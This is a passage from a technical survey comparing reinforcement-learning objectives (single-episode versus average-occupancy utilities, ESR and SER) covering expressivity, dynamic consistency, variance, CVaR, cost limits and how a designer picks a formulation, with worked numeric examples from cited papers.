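Soft FB adds a bonus for randomness during training. Each reward then leads to a randomized policy, and stronger rewards lead to more predictable policies. With two actions that differ only in reward, the policy takes the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the first action's reward minus the second's. Equal rewards give each action probability 1/2, and varying Δ gives every probability strictly between 0 and 1.

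Once the designer supplies a utility F, the method searches over z for the policy whose predicted occupancy has the highest F, so it optimizes a discounted J_inf. Bagatella and colleagues prove that, if training is exact, the family contains a policy as close as desired to the best Markovian one for any differentiable F. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the search will find that policy. The method returns a single randomized policy, unlike earlier methods that return a mixture of several.

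A designer could change the search to score simulated episodes separately, which would select for J_1. But no policy in the family has memory, so none could score above 0.866 in the three rooms.

| Method | Objective | What the policy uses |
|---|---|---|
| Milosevic and Scherf | J_inf | current state |
| Soft FB, Bagatella and colleagues | J_inf | current state |
| EUPG, Roijers and colleagues | ESR | state, time and accrued reward |
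| MOCAC and MOUAC, as Peng and colleagues present them | ESR | state and accrued reward |
| ASMPG, Kar and colleagues | J_1, if F(d_1) is the final reward | learned memory state |

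## Which preferences can each formulation express?

J_1 and J_inf can each express preferences that the other can't. J_inf can rank a coin toss between two outcomes above either outcome, while J_1 can rank an agent that remembers its past above one that doesn't, even when both have the same expected occupancy.

### The independence axiom

In a given environment, a policy produces each possible episode with some probability, so choosing a policy means choosing a lottery over episodes. The single-trial objective averages the episodes' utilities:

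J_1 = Σ_h P(h) F(d_1(h))

where h runs over the possible episodes and P(h) is the probability of h under the policy. J_1 is linear in these probabilities, whatever the shape of F.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences over lotteries amount to maximizing the average of some utility. Their main condition is the independence axiom. Take any three lotteries L, M and N, and a probability α between 0 and 1. An agent that obeys the axiom prefers L to M exactly when it prefers "L with probability α, otherwise N" to "M with probability α, otherwise N". N is equally likely in both mixtures, so it should not affect the choice.

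J_1 obeys the axiom because mixing N into L and M changes their values to αJ_1(L) + (1 − α)J_1(N) and αJ_1(M) + (1 − α)J_1(N), which are in the same order as J_1(L) and J_1(M).

J_inf can violate the independence axiom, because adding the same chance of B to two policies can reverse their order. In the two-door example with entropy as the utility, tossing a fair coin scores 0.693 and always choosing A scores 0. Suppose that something forces the agent through door B in a random half of episodes. The coin-tossing policy then leads through A in a quarter of episodes and scores 0.562, while the always-A policy leads through A in half of episodes and scores 0.693.

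Ranking a coin toss above both of its outcomes violates the axiom. J_inf ranks "always A" and "always B" equally, so under the axiom, replacing A with B inside a lottery makes no difference. The coin toss would then be worth the same as "always B".

### Ranking episodes and ranking policies

Mutti and colleagues compare the two objectives by how well each can rank finished episodes (trajectory orderings) and policies (policy orderings). They claim, without proof, that J_inf is powerful for policy orderings but limited for trajectory orderings because it depends only on the average state distribution, and that finite-trials objectives are better at trajectory orderings and worse at policy orderings.

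If a policy produces the same episode every time, J_1 and J_inf both equal F(d_1), so the two objectives rank individual episodes identically. When a policy can produce different episodes, moving probability from a worse episode to a better one always raises J_1, because J_1 is an average over episodes, but it does not always raise J_inf.

Improving some episodes and leaving the rest unchanged can lower J_inf. Suppose the coin-tosser at the two doors replaces its trips through door A, which score 0, with trips on the shuttle, which score 0.500. Half of its episodes improve and the other half stay the same, so J_1 rises from 0 to 0.250. But the expected occupancy moves from (1/2, 1/2) to (2/5, 3/5), so J_inf falls from 0.693 to 0.673.

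J_inf can express some policy orderings that J_1 can't. Suppose a designer wants the agent to use door A in at least half of all episodes and doesn't care how far it exceeds that share. J_inf expresses this preference with the concave utility F(d) = min(d(A), 1/2). J_1 is linear in p, the probability of choosing A, so if it has the same value at p = 1/2 and p = 1, it has that value everywhere and can't rank p = 1/2 above p = 0.4.

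### A hierarchy of formalisms

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms, or ways of stating a goal. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can reproduce every policy ordering that the other can produce. The paper compares whole orderings, not just the best policies, partly because training often fails to reach the best policy, and the order of the remaining policies then guides learning.

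Their analysis covers both SER and ESR, which they call outer and inner multi-objective reinforcement learning. They prove that ESR is equivalent to averaging an arbitrary function of the trajectory, even with just one reward function. They do this by choosing rewards so that the digits of the return record the whole trajectory. Suppose an environment has nine possible transitions, numbered 0 to 8, and the reward for each is its number. With a discount factor of 0.1, the transitions 3, 1, 4 contribute 3 + 0.1 + 0.04 = 3.14 to the return. Different trajectories have different returns, so a function of the return can assign any value to each trajectory.

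The trick requires discounting. Without it, the three-room episodes "center, left, center, right" and "center, right, center, left" have the same occupancy, so no utility of occupancy can rank one above the other. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that the trick also needs unlimited numerical precision and an arbitrarily complicated function, and that the discount factor has to be very small in a large environment.

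SER is provably equivalent to an arbitrary function of expected occupancy. The equivalence requires a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, so a building with a thousand cells and four actions needs four million rewards.

Their results imply that SER is strictly more expressive than ESR in this hierarchy, since it can express every policy ordering that ESR can and some that ESR cannot. Their proof that ESR cannot express all of SER's orderings uses a threshold on a trajectory's probability, much like the goal of using door A at least half the time.

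### Which policies the theorem covers

That result does not contradict the three-room example, where two policies have the same expected occupancy but different values of J_1, because Subramani and colleagues consider only stationary policies. They chose stationary policies because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce them.

The proof depends on this restriction. A stationary policy's expected occupancy determines how often it takes each action in each state it visits. Those frequencies and the transition probabilities determine the probability of every trajectory, and therefore J_1.

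The environment with one action that continues the episode and one that ends it shows how the theorem works and how it fails when an agent has a clock. With γ = 0.9, let the return G be the discounted number of times the agent continues, and let the utility be −(G − 1.9)². A stationary agent with an average return of 1.9 must continue with probability 0.70 at each step, which fixes the distribution of episode lengths and gives an ESR of −3.56. An agent with a clock can continue exactly twice and then stop, so its return is 1.9 in every episode and its ESR is 0. Both agents have the same expected occupancy and an SER of 0, so no function of average returns can rank one above the other.

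In the three-room example, policies can already depend on the time step, but whether a function of expected occupancy can reproduce J_1 depends on whether they can also use memory. A memoryless agent scores 0.866 under J_1 whatever it does on its last move, so a constant function reproduces J_1 for all memoryless policies. No function of expected occupancy reproduces J_1 once policies can use memory, because the agent that seeks the unseen room has the same expected occupancy as the coin-tosser but a higher J_1. Recording actions, transitions and time steps as well would not help, because the two agents are equally likely to make each move at each step.

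In an appendix on policies with memory, Subramani and colleagues note that a reward machine, which tracks some features of the episode and changes the reward accordingly, can give different total rewards to two policies with the same occupancy. In the three rooms, a reward machine could record which side room the agent visits first and give a reward of 1 for entering the other one. The agent that seeks the unseen room would receive 1 in every episode, and the coin-tosser would receive 1/2 on average.

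Their table for policies with memory leaves open whether SER can express everything that ESR can. The three rooms show that it can't. ESR can't express everything that SER can either, because if a formalism can't express an ordering over stationary policies, it still can't when more policies are added. The remark by Mutti and colleagues about policy orderings is right for stationary policies if F can be any function, not only a concave one. It does not hold for the policies with memory that their paper recommends for a single trial.

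A designer can restore the hierarchy by putting the memory into the state, which is always possible, as *It's a matter of timescale* notes. In the three rooms, the designer can split the second visit to the center into "center after left" and "center after right". The expected occupancy of the enlarged environment then gives the probability that the agent sees both side rooms, and J_1 is 1.040 times that probability plus 0.693 times the probability that it doesn't. J_1 is therefore linear in the expected occupancy, so an ordinary reward is enough. The drawback is the larger state space that makes planning for J_1 hard.

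The two formulations differ less for a designer who cares only about which policy is optimal. J_inf can make any policy optimal if F measures closeness to that policy's expected occupancy, but every other policy with the same expected occupancy is then optimal too. J_1 can make a coin toss between two policies optimal only if both policies are optimal too.

### Keeping to a plan

Subramani and colleagues point out that, with finitely many possible trajectories, any ranking of lotteries that ESR can't express must violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence or continuity axiom. Continuity rules out preferences in which one outcome is infinitely more important than another. They add that someone who accepts both axioms might wonder whether more expressive formalisms have much to offer.

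One argument for independence concerns dynamic consistency, which means that whenever an agent reaches a later point in its plan, it still prefers to carry out the rest. Under J_1 this follows from linearity. At any time step, J_1 is the average, over the histories so far, of the expected utility after each history. If the agent could raise its expected utility by changing the plan after a history it might reach, the same change to the original plan would raise J_1, so the original plan was not optimal.

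This works only if the agent counts what it has already collected. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2024) gives an example where it does not. The agent first collects (1, 0), then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). To compute its utility, take the distance from the target (3.5, 20) on each objective, divide the second distance by 19, and negate the larger of the two results.

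| Choice | Total from the start | Utility | Remaining reward only | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 20) | (3, 20) | −0.5 | (2, 20) | −1.5 |
| (3, 1) | (4, 1) | −1 | (3, 1) | −1 |

At the start, the agent plans to take (2, 20). If it evaluates only the remaining reward when it reaches the choice, it switches to (3, 1). An agent that adds its accrued reward to both options still takes (2, 20). Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues study SER, but ESR gives the same values here because nothing in the example is random.

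Under J_inf, an agent that remembers the past can still fail to carry out its plan. Suppose the agent in front of the two doors tosses its coin, sees it land on A, and plans again before moving. Going through A now gives an expected occupancy of (1, 0) and a score of 0, while tossing again gives a score of 0.693, so the agent tosses again. The same reasoning applies after every toss. Keeping track of accrued reward doesn't change the choice, because the agent hasn't collected any yet.

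Economists know this problem from theories of choice that drop the independence axiom. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replied that the argument relies on a hidden assumption, consequentialism. A consequentialist agent evaluates the rest of its plan as if starting afresh, ignoring what might have happened instead. Machina argued that an agent whose preferences violate independence has no reason to do this, because the risk it bore that the coin would land the other way still matters to it.

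An agent that follows Machina's advice evaluates the whole plan, including what it would have done if the coin had landed on B. Going through A follows the original fair-coin plan, which scores 0.693. Tossing a second time only if the first toss lands on A would send the agent through A a quarter of the time and through B the rest, which scores 0.562. The agent therefore goes through A as planned.

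The objection to Machina is that this agent's choices depend on events that can no longer happen. Suppose chance lets the agent choose a door in half of all episodes and sends it through B in the other half. The best plan under J_inf is then to choose A. If chance would instead have sent it through A, the best plan is to choose B. When the agent gets to choose, its options and its record are the same in both cases, yet it picks a different door depending on where chance would otherwise have sent it. The economist Peter Hammond showed that this is unavoidable, because an agent that is both dynamically consistent and consequentialist must maximize expected utility.

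How much this matters depends on whether the other outcomes actually occur. If many robots run the same policy, about half of them end up behind B, so a robot that goes through A helps balance the total. With only one robot and one episode, there is no other outcome to balance. Machina's reply is also more persuasive when the toss itself has value, as in a fair lottery between two people.

An agent that carries out a stored policy never reconsiders, so it behaves as Machina recommends without reasoning about it. The problem arises when an agent replans during the episode, as in tree search. A planner for J_1 can do this safely if it tracks the occupancy so far. A planner for J_inf also needs to know how likely the other branches were and what it would have done in them. The Space Traders agent has the same problem at planet B, where the right route depends on missions that failed before reaching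 it.

### Goals with no best policy

Some utilities have no optimal policy. But Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that under SER, if the environment is finite and the utility is continuous, every starting state has an optimal stationary policy. This is because the set of achievable average return vectors is closed and bounded, and a continuous function on such a set reaches a maximum.

Their counterexample with a discontinuous utility function has one choice, between returns of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The utility of a return (x, y) is 1/|x − y| if x ≠ y, and 0 otherwise. An agent that picks the first option with probability p has an average return of (p, 1 − p), whose utility is 1/|2p − 1| when p ≠ 0.5. This is 50 at p = 0.49 and 500 at p = 0.499, but the utility is 0 at p = 0.5, so for every policy there is a better one. Under ESR, all policies are equally good because each outcome has a utility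 of 1.

A concave utility can also lack a maximum if it jumps at the edge of its domain. Suppose a designer wants the agent to take door A as rarely as possible without ruling it out, and sets F(d) = −d(A) when d(A) is positive and −1 when it is 0. J_inf increases as the probability of A shrinks, but drops to −1 when that probability reaches zero. Under J_1, an episode scores −1 whichever door the agent takes.

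With finitely many states, actions and steps, J_1 always has an optimal policy, but in an endless episode it may not. For example, suppose an agent that stops at step t gets a return of γ^t and a utility of 1 − γ^t, while an agent that never stops gets a utility of 0. No policy is optimal, because stopping later always gives a higher utility but never stopping gives the lowest. In 2026, Rodriguez-Soto extended the analysis of which utilities have optimal policies to cover ESR.

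A policy that is optimal from one state may not be optimal from another, even if the utility is smooth. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues show this using the same choice between (2, 20) and (3, 1), but with the utility √(x² + 1) + y/20. From the start, (3, 1) is slightly better, with a utility of 4.17 against 4.16. From the next state, counting only the remaining reward, (2, 20) is better, with a utility of 3.24 against 3.21. They prove that no randomized stationary policy is optimal from both states.

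Neither criterion can express a strict priority, such as a robot that should be as safe as possible on average and consider speed only to break ties, if safety and speed can both vary continuously. No real-valued function of policies represents this ordering, because each level of safety would need its own interval of utilities to rank the speeds at that level. These intervals could not overlap, and only countably many such intervals fit on the number line, but there are uncountably many levels of safety. If the designer is choosing among finitely many policies, a large enough weight on safety produces the same ranking.

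## Can a goal need both levels, or neither?

Besides the single episode and the average over all episodes, there is a third place to apply a utility. A designer can apply it to the rewards at each time step and add up the results:

E[Σ_t u(r_t)]

If the state and action fix the reward vector r_t, then u(r_t) is an ordinary reward, and an ordinary algorithm can maximize its total. A per-step utility suits harms that come from single events. *It's a matter of timescale* gives the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, so many light bumps can be less dangerous than one hard crash.

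### Toxic exposure on three timescales

Mertens and colleagues, who wrote that paper, argue that one goal can involve all three levels. In their example, a company assigns three workers to three tasks every day for 30 days. A worker's daily dose of a toxin is the task's toxicity times one minus the worker's skill, plus some random noise. Without the noise, the doses are:

| Worker | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
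|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 (skill 0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

Each worker contributes a utility between 0 and 1 that falls along an S-shaped curve as the dose rises and equals 1/2 at the dose limit. The limit is 25 for daily doses and 400 for monthly doses. The per-step objective uses the daily curve. ESR applies the monthly curve to each month's doses, and SER applies it to the average monthly doses. A combined objective divides the daily utility by 30 and then multiplies all three utilities together.

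Mertens and colleagues trained a different algorithm for each objective, with three random seeds, and obtained four kinds of schedule:

- **Per-step:** workers mostly stay on the task that matches their skill, so the most skilled worker does the most toxic task.
- **ESR:** workers rotate, and all three end the month near 400, although some daily doses exceed 25.
- **SER:** workers 1 and 2 rotate and stay below 400, while worker 3, the least skilled, takes much larger doses.
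- **Combined:** worker 3 does the most toxic task even more often than under SER.

They conclude that the company can't protect everyone and needs more workers or better equipment. The arithmetic supports this. A worker's dose divided by one minus the worker's skill is the toxicity of the task, and the three toxicities always add up to 105 a day. If all three workers receive the same monthly dose, that dose must be 406, so no schedule keeps every average at or below 400.

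The experiment is weaker evidence that the objectives themselves call for these four schedules. Without noise, a fixed schedule gives the same doses every month, so ESR and SER assign it the same utility:

| Schedule | Monthly utility | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|
| Equal doses for all three workers | 1.40 | below 6 |
| Each worker on the task that matches their skill | 1.92 | 10.9 |
| Worker 3 always on task 1, worker 1 on task 2, worker 2 on task 3 | 1.98 | 7.9 |

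Sacrificing worker 3 therefore also scores higher under ESR than the balanced schedule that the ESR algorithm found. Matching tasks to skills scores higher under the combined objective than the sacrifice that the combined objective's algorithm found. The noise changes neither ranking. At least two of the four learned schedules were not optimal for their own objective, so some of the differences between them come from the algorithms.

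The sacrifice occurs because the utility curve is almost flat far above 400, so further exposure there barely lowers utility. Multiplying the utilities doesn't prevent this, because each factor is a sum over workers, and one worker's ruin lowers a factor by at most a third of its maximum.

The same paper suggests other goals with several timescales. In radiation therapy, each session must spare the surrounding organs, while the total dose must kill the tumor. A business may care about both its average delivery time and the few customers who wait very long. A limit on exposure over 90 days would be an n-trial objective with n = 3.

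### A utility inside the average and another outside

Kim and colleagues combine the episode level and the average level in one formula:

G(E[F(R)])

In the Aggregation–Expectation–Transformation (AET) framework, F turns one episode's return vector into one or more utilities, and G combines the averages of those utilities into a single number. The formula reduces to SER when F leaves the return vector unchanged and G = u, and to ESR when F = u and G leaves its input unchanged.

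One family of objectives ranges from ESR to SER. A parameter α controls how much of the curvature is in G, with ESR at α = 0 and, apart from a small shift in the returns, SER at α = 1. In the example with return vectors (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), the balanced action is best when α is below 1/2, and a fair coin toss between the extremes is best when α is above 1/2. The two tie at α = 1/2, where F depends on the square roots of the returns. The square roots are (2, 2) for the balanced action, and (3, 1) or (1, 3) for the coin toss, which average to (2, 2).

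To optimize such objectives, Kim and colleagues first spread the episode's utility over its steps. The agent keeps track of its accrued reward, and each step pays the resulting change in F:

step reward = F(accrued reward + new reward) − F(accrued reward)

Adding up these differences cancels everything except the final utility and a constant. In the fishing problem, where each grilled fish needs two pieces of wood, an agent with four pieces of wood and one fish has a utility of 1. Catching a second fish gives a reward of 1, and gathering a fifth piece of wood gives a reward of 0. The agent receives feedback during the episode instead of only at the end.

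With these step rewards, E[F(R)] is linear in the expected occupancy of the enlarged states, which include accrued reward and time, so AET is an expected-occupancy objective on the enlarged environment. The best policy may need memory because of F and randomization because of G.

Kim and colleagues' algorithm, AETDICE, works offline, meaning that it learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes:

1. Add the accrued reward and time step to every recorded state, and compute the step rewards.
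2. Estimate how much more or less often the best policy would visit each recorded state-action pair than the data do. A penalty keeps the policy close to the data.
3. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving each one a weight equal to the ratio from step 2.

AETDICE avoids the bias of applying G to a small-sample average by treating the average utilities as separate unknowns and tying them to the occupancy with a constraint. But the same bias returns where the algorithm replaces the expected value of the next state, inside a convex function, with the value of one recorded next state. This replacement is exact only when transitions are deterministic.

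### What AETDICE achieved

In the taxi problem with two groups of passengers, Kim and colleagues trained separate policies for ESR, SER and the intermediate objective with α = 0.5, then scored each policy under all three objectives. Scores are on a logarithmic scale, and higher is better.

| Trained for | ESR score | Intermediate score | SER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | 1.197 | −0.797 | 1.130 |
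| Intermediate | 0.193 | −0.788 | 1.748 |
| SER | 0.110 | −1.045 | 1.804 |

Each policy did best on its own objective, although the intermediate policy led by only 0.009. The policies also used memory differently. For example, when the taxi had served the first group three times by halfway through an episode, the ESR policy switched to the second group, the SER policy stayed with the first, and the intermediate policy chose between them at random.

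A simpler method was at least as good on some tasks. In a maze with three goals, an existing offline algorithm that used the step rewards for ESR scored 7.20 on ESR, while AETDICE scored 6.79. On the intermediate objective, the same ESR policy scored 12.03 and AETDICE scored 12.04, a difference within the error.

The clearest case for using both levels is a simulated four-legged robot with separate objectives for moving in two perpendicular directions. Kim and colleagues set F to exp(R/50) for each objective, which rewards specializing within an episode, and G to the sum of logarithms, which rewards balance across episodes. AETDICE learned to go in one direction in 67% of episodes and in the other in 33%. It scored 13.69, compared with 13.05 for the best method that used a linear F.

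A mixture of two ESR policies would do about as well. An ESR policy trained for the first direction had average utilities of 1,296 and 327, and one trained for the second had 87 and 2,393. Choosing between them with a fair coin at the start of each episode averages these utilities to 692 and 1,360, for a score of 13.75. With a concave G, the best AET policy can always be a mixture of policies that are each optimal for some weighted ESR objective, but the designer has to find the right weights.

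AETDICE also needs recorded data that covers varied combinations of state, time and accrued reward. Kim and colleagues note that this coverage becomes harder to achieve with every added objective.

### Variance

Some measures of risk are neither F(d^pi) nor E[F(d_1)]. The variance of a return R is a function of two averages:

Var(R) = E[R²] − (E[R])²

The objective of mean return minus λ times the variance fits the AET formula with F(R) = (R, R²) and G(x, y) = x − λ(y − x²). But this G is convex in x, so it doesn't meet AETDICE's assumption that G is concave.

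Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, turn the problem into a family of ESR problems. The average squared distance between R and a fixed number y is smallest when y is the mean, and it then equals the variance. Therefore

E[R] − λ Var(R) = max_y E[R − λ(R − y)²]

For each y, the right-hand side is an ESR objective. The best policy overall is the best ESR policy for the best y. It can therefore be deterministic, but it may need to depend on the reward accrued so far.

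Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example where memory helps. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1, with zero variance. An agent without memory can't remove the variance of the first reward. With a variance penalty of λ = 3, the agent that remembers scores 1, and the best memoryless agent, which always takes 1, scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

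Xia and Yu's algorithm alternates between setting y to the current policy's mean and finding the best policy for that y. They prove that it reaches a local optimum, which may not be the best policy. In this example, if the algorithm starts with the policy of always taking 1, it sets y = 1.5. Always taking 1 is still best for that y, so the algorithm stops at 0.75.

Penalizing variance can also make an agent give up reward. For a fixed y, the utility R − λ(R − y)² peaks at R = y + 1/(2λ) and falls as R increases further. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that a decision maker with unexpectedly large early gains may deliberately seek losses afterward to keep the variance small.

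With a limit on variance, unlike a penalty, the best policy may have to randomize. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, and another gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1. If the variance may not exceed 1/2, a deterministic agent has to take the first action and receives 0. An agent that takes the second action with probability 0.29, and the first otherwise, stays within the limit and receives 0.29 on average.

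### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst α share of episodes. It is not a function of expected occupancy. In the three-room example, the agent that seeks the unseen room and the coin-tosser have the same expected occupancy. With a reward of 1 for each step in L, the first agent always earns 1, but the coin-tosser earns 0 in a quarter of episodes, so their CVaRs at α = 1/4 are 1 and 0.

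CVaR is not an average over episodes either. An even mixture of a policy that always earns 0 and one that always earns 10 has a CVaR of 0 at α = 1/2, although the two policies' own CVaRs average 5.

A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 connects CVaR to ESR:

CVaR_α(R) = max_η { η − (1/α) E[max(0, η − R)] }

The expectation is the average shortfall below a target η. For example, let the return be 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, and let α = 0.2. Half of the worst 20% of episodes return 0 and the other half return 10, so the CVaR is 5. The formula reaches its maximum at η = 10, where it equals 10 − 5 × 0.1 × 10 = 5.

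For a fixed target η, the expression in braces is an ESR objective with the concave utility η − max(0, η − R)/α. Maximizing CVaR therefore means solving an ESR problem for each target and keeping the best result. As with variance, the agent may need to remember the reward it has accumulated so far, but it doesn't need to randomize.

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, address a practical problem with this approach. The classical method, which Bäuerle and Ott introduced in 2011, gives no feedback until the end. In endless discounted problems, a learner that keeps its value estimates bounded then converges to zero everywhere, so its estimates don't show which action is better. Muni and colleagues instead reward the agent at every step for reducing its shortfall from the target. If the target is 10 and the agent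 has 7, gaining another 5 brings a reward of 3, and later gains bring none. Like Kim and colleagues' step rewards, these rewards add up to the final utility plus a constant. One run of the algorithm produces policies for every target, and therefore every risk level.

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) extend planning with accrued reward to a wider class of goals that depend on the distribution of returns, including CVaR, constraints, and keeping several returns near a target. Their method predicts whole distributions instead of averages. They also trained one agent to play Pong to various final scores, setting the desired score through the initial accrued reward.

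A designer has to check which quantity a CVaR applies to. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to the cost of a single step in the long run, not to an episode's total cost. If state and action determine the distribution of that single-step cost, this CVaR is a function of expected occupancy. For example, a machine that costs 10 at every tenth step and 0 otherwise has an average cost of 10 over its worst 10% of steps, even though its total over any 100 consecutive steps is always 100.

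### Matching a distribution of returns

An imitator can match an expert's average occupancy and still take very different risks. To match the risks too, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, compare the imitator's whole distribution of returns with the expert's. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. Scoring each episode by its distance to the expert's average occupancy wouldn't match the risks, because it penalizes the imitator for varying between episodes as the expert does.

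This goal also fits the AET formula. F records which return the episode produced, E[F(R)] lists the probability of each return, and G is minus the distance to the expert's probabilities. G is concave, and the agent may need both memory and randomization. If the environment is deterministic but the expert's returns vary, the agent has to randomize to match them. If the expert is the three-room agent that seeks the unseen room and earns 1 per step in L, its return is always 1. Every memoryless agent goes back to the same room half the time, and its return is then 0 or 2, so its distance from the expert is 0.5. Lazzati and Metelli prove the same minimum distance in a three-step example.

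For a known reward, they show that an agent can match the expert's return distribution exactly by copying how often the expert takes each action for each combination of state, time step and reward accrued so far. To limit memory use, they round each reward to a multiple of θ, which adds an error of at most θ times the episode length.

They propose two algorithms. RS-BC estimates the expert's action frequencies directly from demonstrations. RS-KT estimates the expert's distribution of returns and, using known transition probabilities, solves a linear program for the policy whose return distribution is closest to that estimate. They compare these with two standard imitation methods that ignore accrued reward, on 50 random problems with two states, two actions and five steps. The table gives the average distance from the expert after 10,000 demonstrations.

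| Method | Expert with memory, θ = 0.05 | Expert with memory, θ = 0.5 | Memoryless expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| RS-KT | 0.011 | 0.106 | 0.010 |
| Behavioral cloning | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.003 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.005 |

More data didn't help the standard methods much when the expert used memory, because no memoryless policy could match the expert. Behavioral cloning, which copies the expert's action frequencies in each state and time step, performed best when the expert was memoryless. Coarse rounding made RS-KT worse than both standard methods.

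The number of demonstrations that RS-KT needs doesn't grow with the number of states. With 300 states, RS-BC still had an error of 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations, while the estimate of the expert's return distribution had an error of 0.008. Lazzati and Metelli did not run RS-KT itself on these problems, because the linear program was too slow.

### Limits on cost

A limit on cost can also apply either to the average over episodes or to every episode. Suppose door A brings a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, door B brings a reward of 2 and no cost, and the limit is 2. If the limit applies to the average, the agent can choose between the doors with a fair coin and earn 6 on average, but half of its episodes cost twice the limit. If the limit applies to every episode, the agent must always choose B and earns 2.

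A limit on average cost and a limit on each episode's cost can use the same utility, which equals the reward if the cost is within the limit and minus infinity otherwise. SER applies this utility to the average reward and cost, while ESR applies it to the reward and cost of each episode. An agent may have to track its accrued cost to keep every episode within the limit, and it may have to randomize to make full use of an average limit.

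Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, compare the two kinds of limit for long-run averages. A policy meets a sample-path constraint if its average cost over an endless run stays below the limit with probability 1. They show that this is equivalent to limiting expected average cost in some classes of problems but leads to different policies in many others. Under the expected limit, there may be no near-optimal stationary policy.

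For example, an agent starts in room X, where each step brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and it can move irreversibly to room Y, where both are 0. The limit on average cost is 1/2. Under the expected limit, the best agent tosses a fair coin once to decide whether to stay in X forever or leave at once, for an expected average reward of 1/2. A stationary agent can't match this, because it breaks the limit if it never leaves X, and if it has a positive probability of leaving at each step, it eventually leaves in every run and its long-run average reward is 0. Under the sample-path limit, the agent must leave X in every run, so the best possible average reward is 0, which a stationary policy achieves.

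Ross and Varadarajan prove that nearly optimal stationary policies exist under the sample-path limit if the agent can get from any state to any other and some policy meets the limit. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) extends this result to problems where the agent can become stuck. These are also the problems in which Bellman's principle can fail under an expected limit, as in *On constrained Markov decision processes*.

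A designer can also use both levels by allowing a small share of episodes to exceed the limit. F records whether each episode went over, and G restricts how often that happens on average. If at most 10% of episodes may cost more than 2, the agent at the doors chooses A with probability 0.1 and earns 2.8 on average.

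## Which formulation does a designer's goal call for?

Researchers usually choose between SER and ESR by asking how often someone will use the policy. Hayes and colleagues, following earlier work by Roijers and colleagues, advise ESR if the user's utility comes from a single execution and SER if it comes from the average over many executions. Their example for ESR is a patient who has only one chance to choose a treatment. For SER, *It's a matter of timescale* describes a company that edits many videos on its servers every day and cares about average power use, throughput and delay. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) studies players who can invest in a shared fund, and uses SER because the players interact repeatedly.

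Counting executions gives the wrong answer when many people use a policy once each. In the treatment example from Röpke and colleagues, utility is effectiveness times comfort. Plan A provides only one of the two, at random, and plan B provides 0.45 of each. If a million patients receive the same plan, the hospital executes its policy a million times, so counting executions would favor SER. Under SER, plan A ranks higher because its average outcome of (0.5, 0.5) has a utility of 0.25, compared with 0.2025 for plan B. But no patient on plan A experiences that average, so the total utility for the million patients is 0 under plan A and 202,500 under plan B.

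If each episode has its own utility, running more episodes doesn't make plan A a better choice, because the average utility per episode converges to J_1, not J_inf, as the number of episodes grows.

An example from Hayes and colleagues also shows that the number of executions doesn't determine which formulation is appropriate. Two commuters make the same journey every working day. One has a flexible employer and can be late on some days if early days make up for it, so SER is appropriate. The other has an employer who fines every late arrival, so ESR is needed. Suppose the train always arrives 5 minutes early, while driving gets the commuter there 20 minutes early or 10 minutes late with equal probability. Both options average 5 minutes early, but the commuter with the strict employer would be fined on about half the days they drive. The fuller criterion in Hayes and colleagues, based on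 whether utility comes from single outcomes or from their average, gives the right formulation for each commuter.

In the game studied by Orzan and colleagues, choosing SER removes the attitude to risk that the utility was meant to express. A player's utility is the collective return raised to the power β, plus the individual return, and they call a player with β below 1 risk-averse. Under SER, the exponent applies to the expected collective return. With β = 1/2, a certain return of 4 and an even chance of 0 or 8 both contribute √4 = 2, so the player is indifferent between them. Under ESR, the gamble contributes only about 1.41. Under SER, then, β affects only how a player trades collective returns against individual ones.

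### The record and the offset

A better test is to identify the record over which the benefit or harm is nonlinear, and check whether good and bad episodes in that record offset each other.

The record is the set of events that jointly produce the effect. It could be one patient's course of treatment, a month of discharges into a lake, or the data from fifty robot runs. The designer should use J_1 if the record is one episode and J_n if it combines n episodes. J_inf approximates J_n well when n is large and the episodes are independent. J_inf is also the right objective when the goal concerns the probabilities themselves, as it can in a fair lottery.

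The designer has to ask whether good outcomes offset bad ones, because it is possible to average outcomes even when they don't. A lake mixes what flows into it, so a clean day makes up for a dirty one unless a single day's discharge is enough to kill the fish. One hospital patient's comfort doesn't relieve another's pain, even though the hospital can average their results. A trading firm's later profits can offset its earlier losses, unless those losses bankrupt it first.

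### From hospitals to reservoirs

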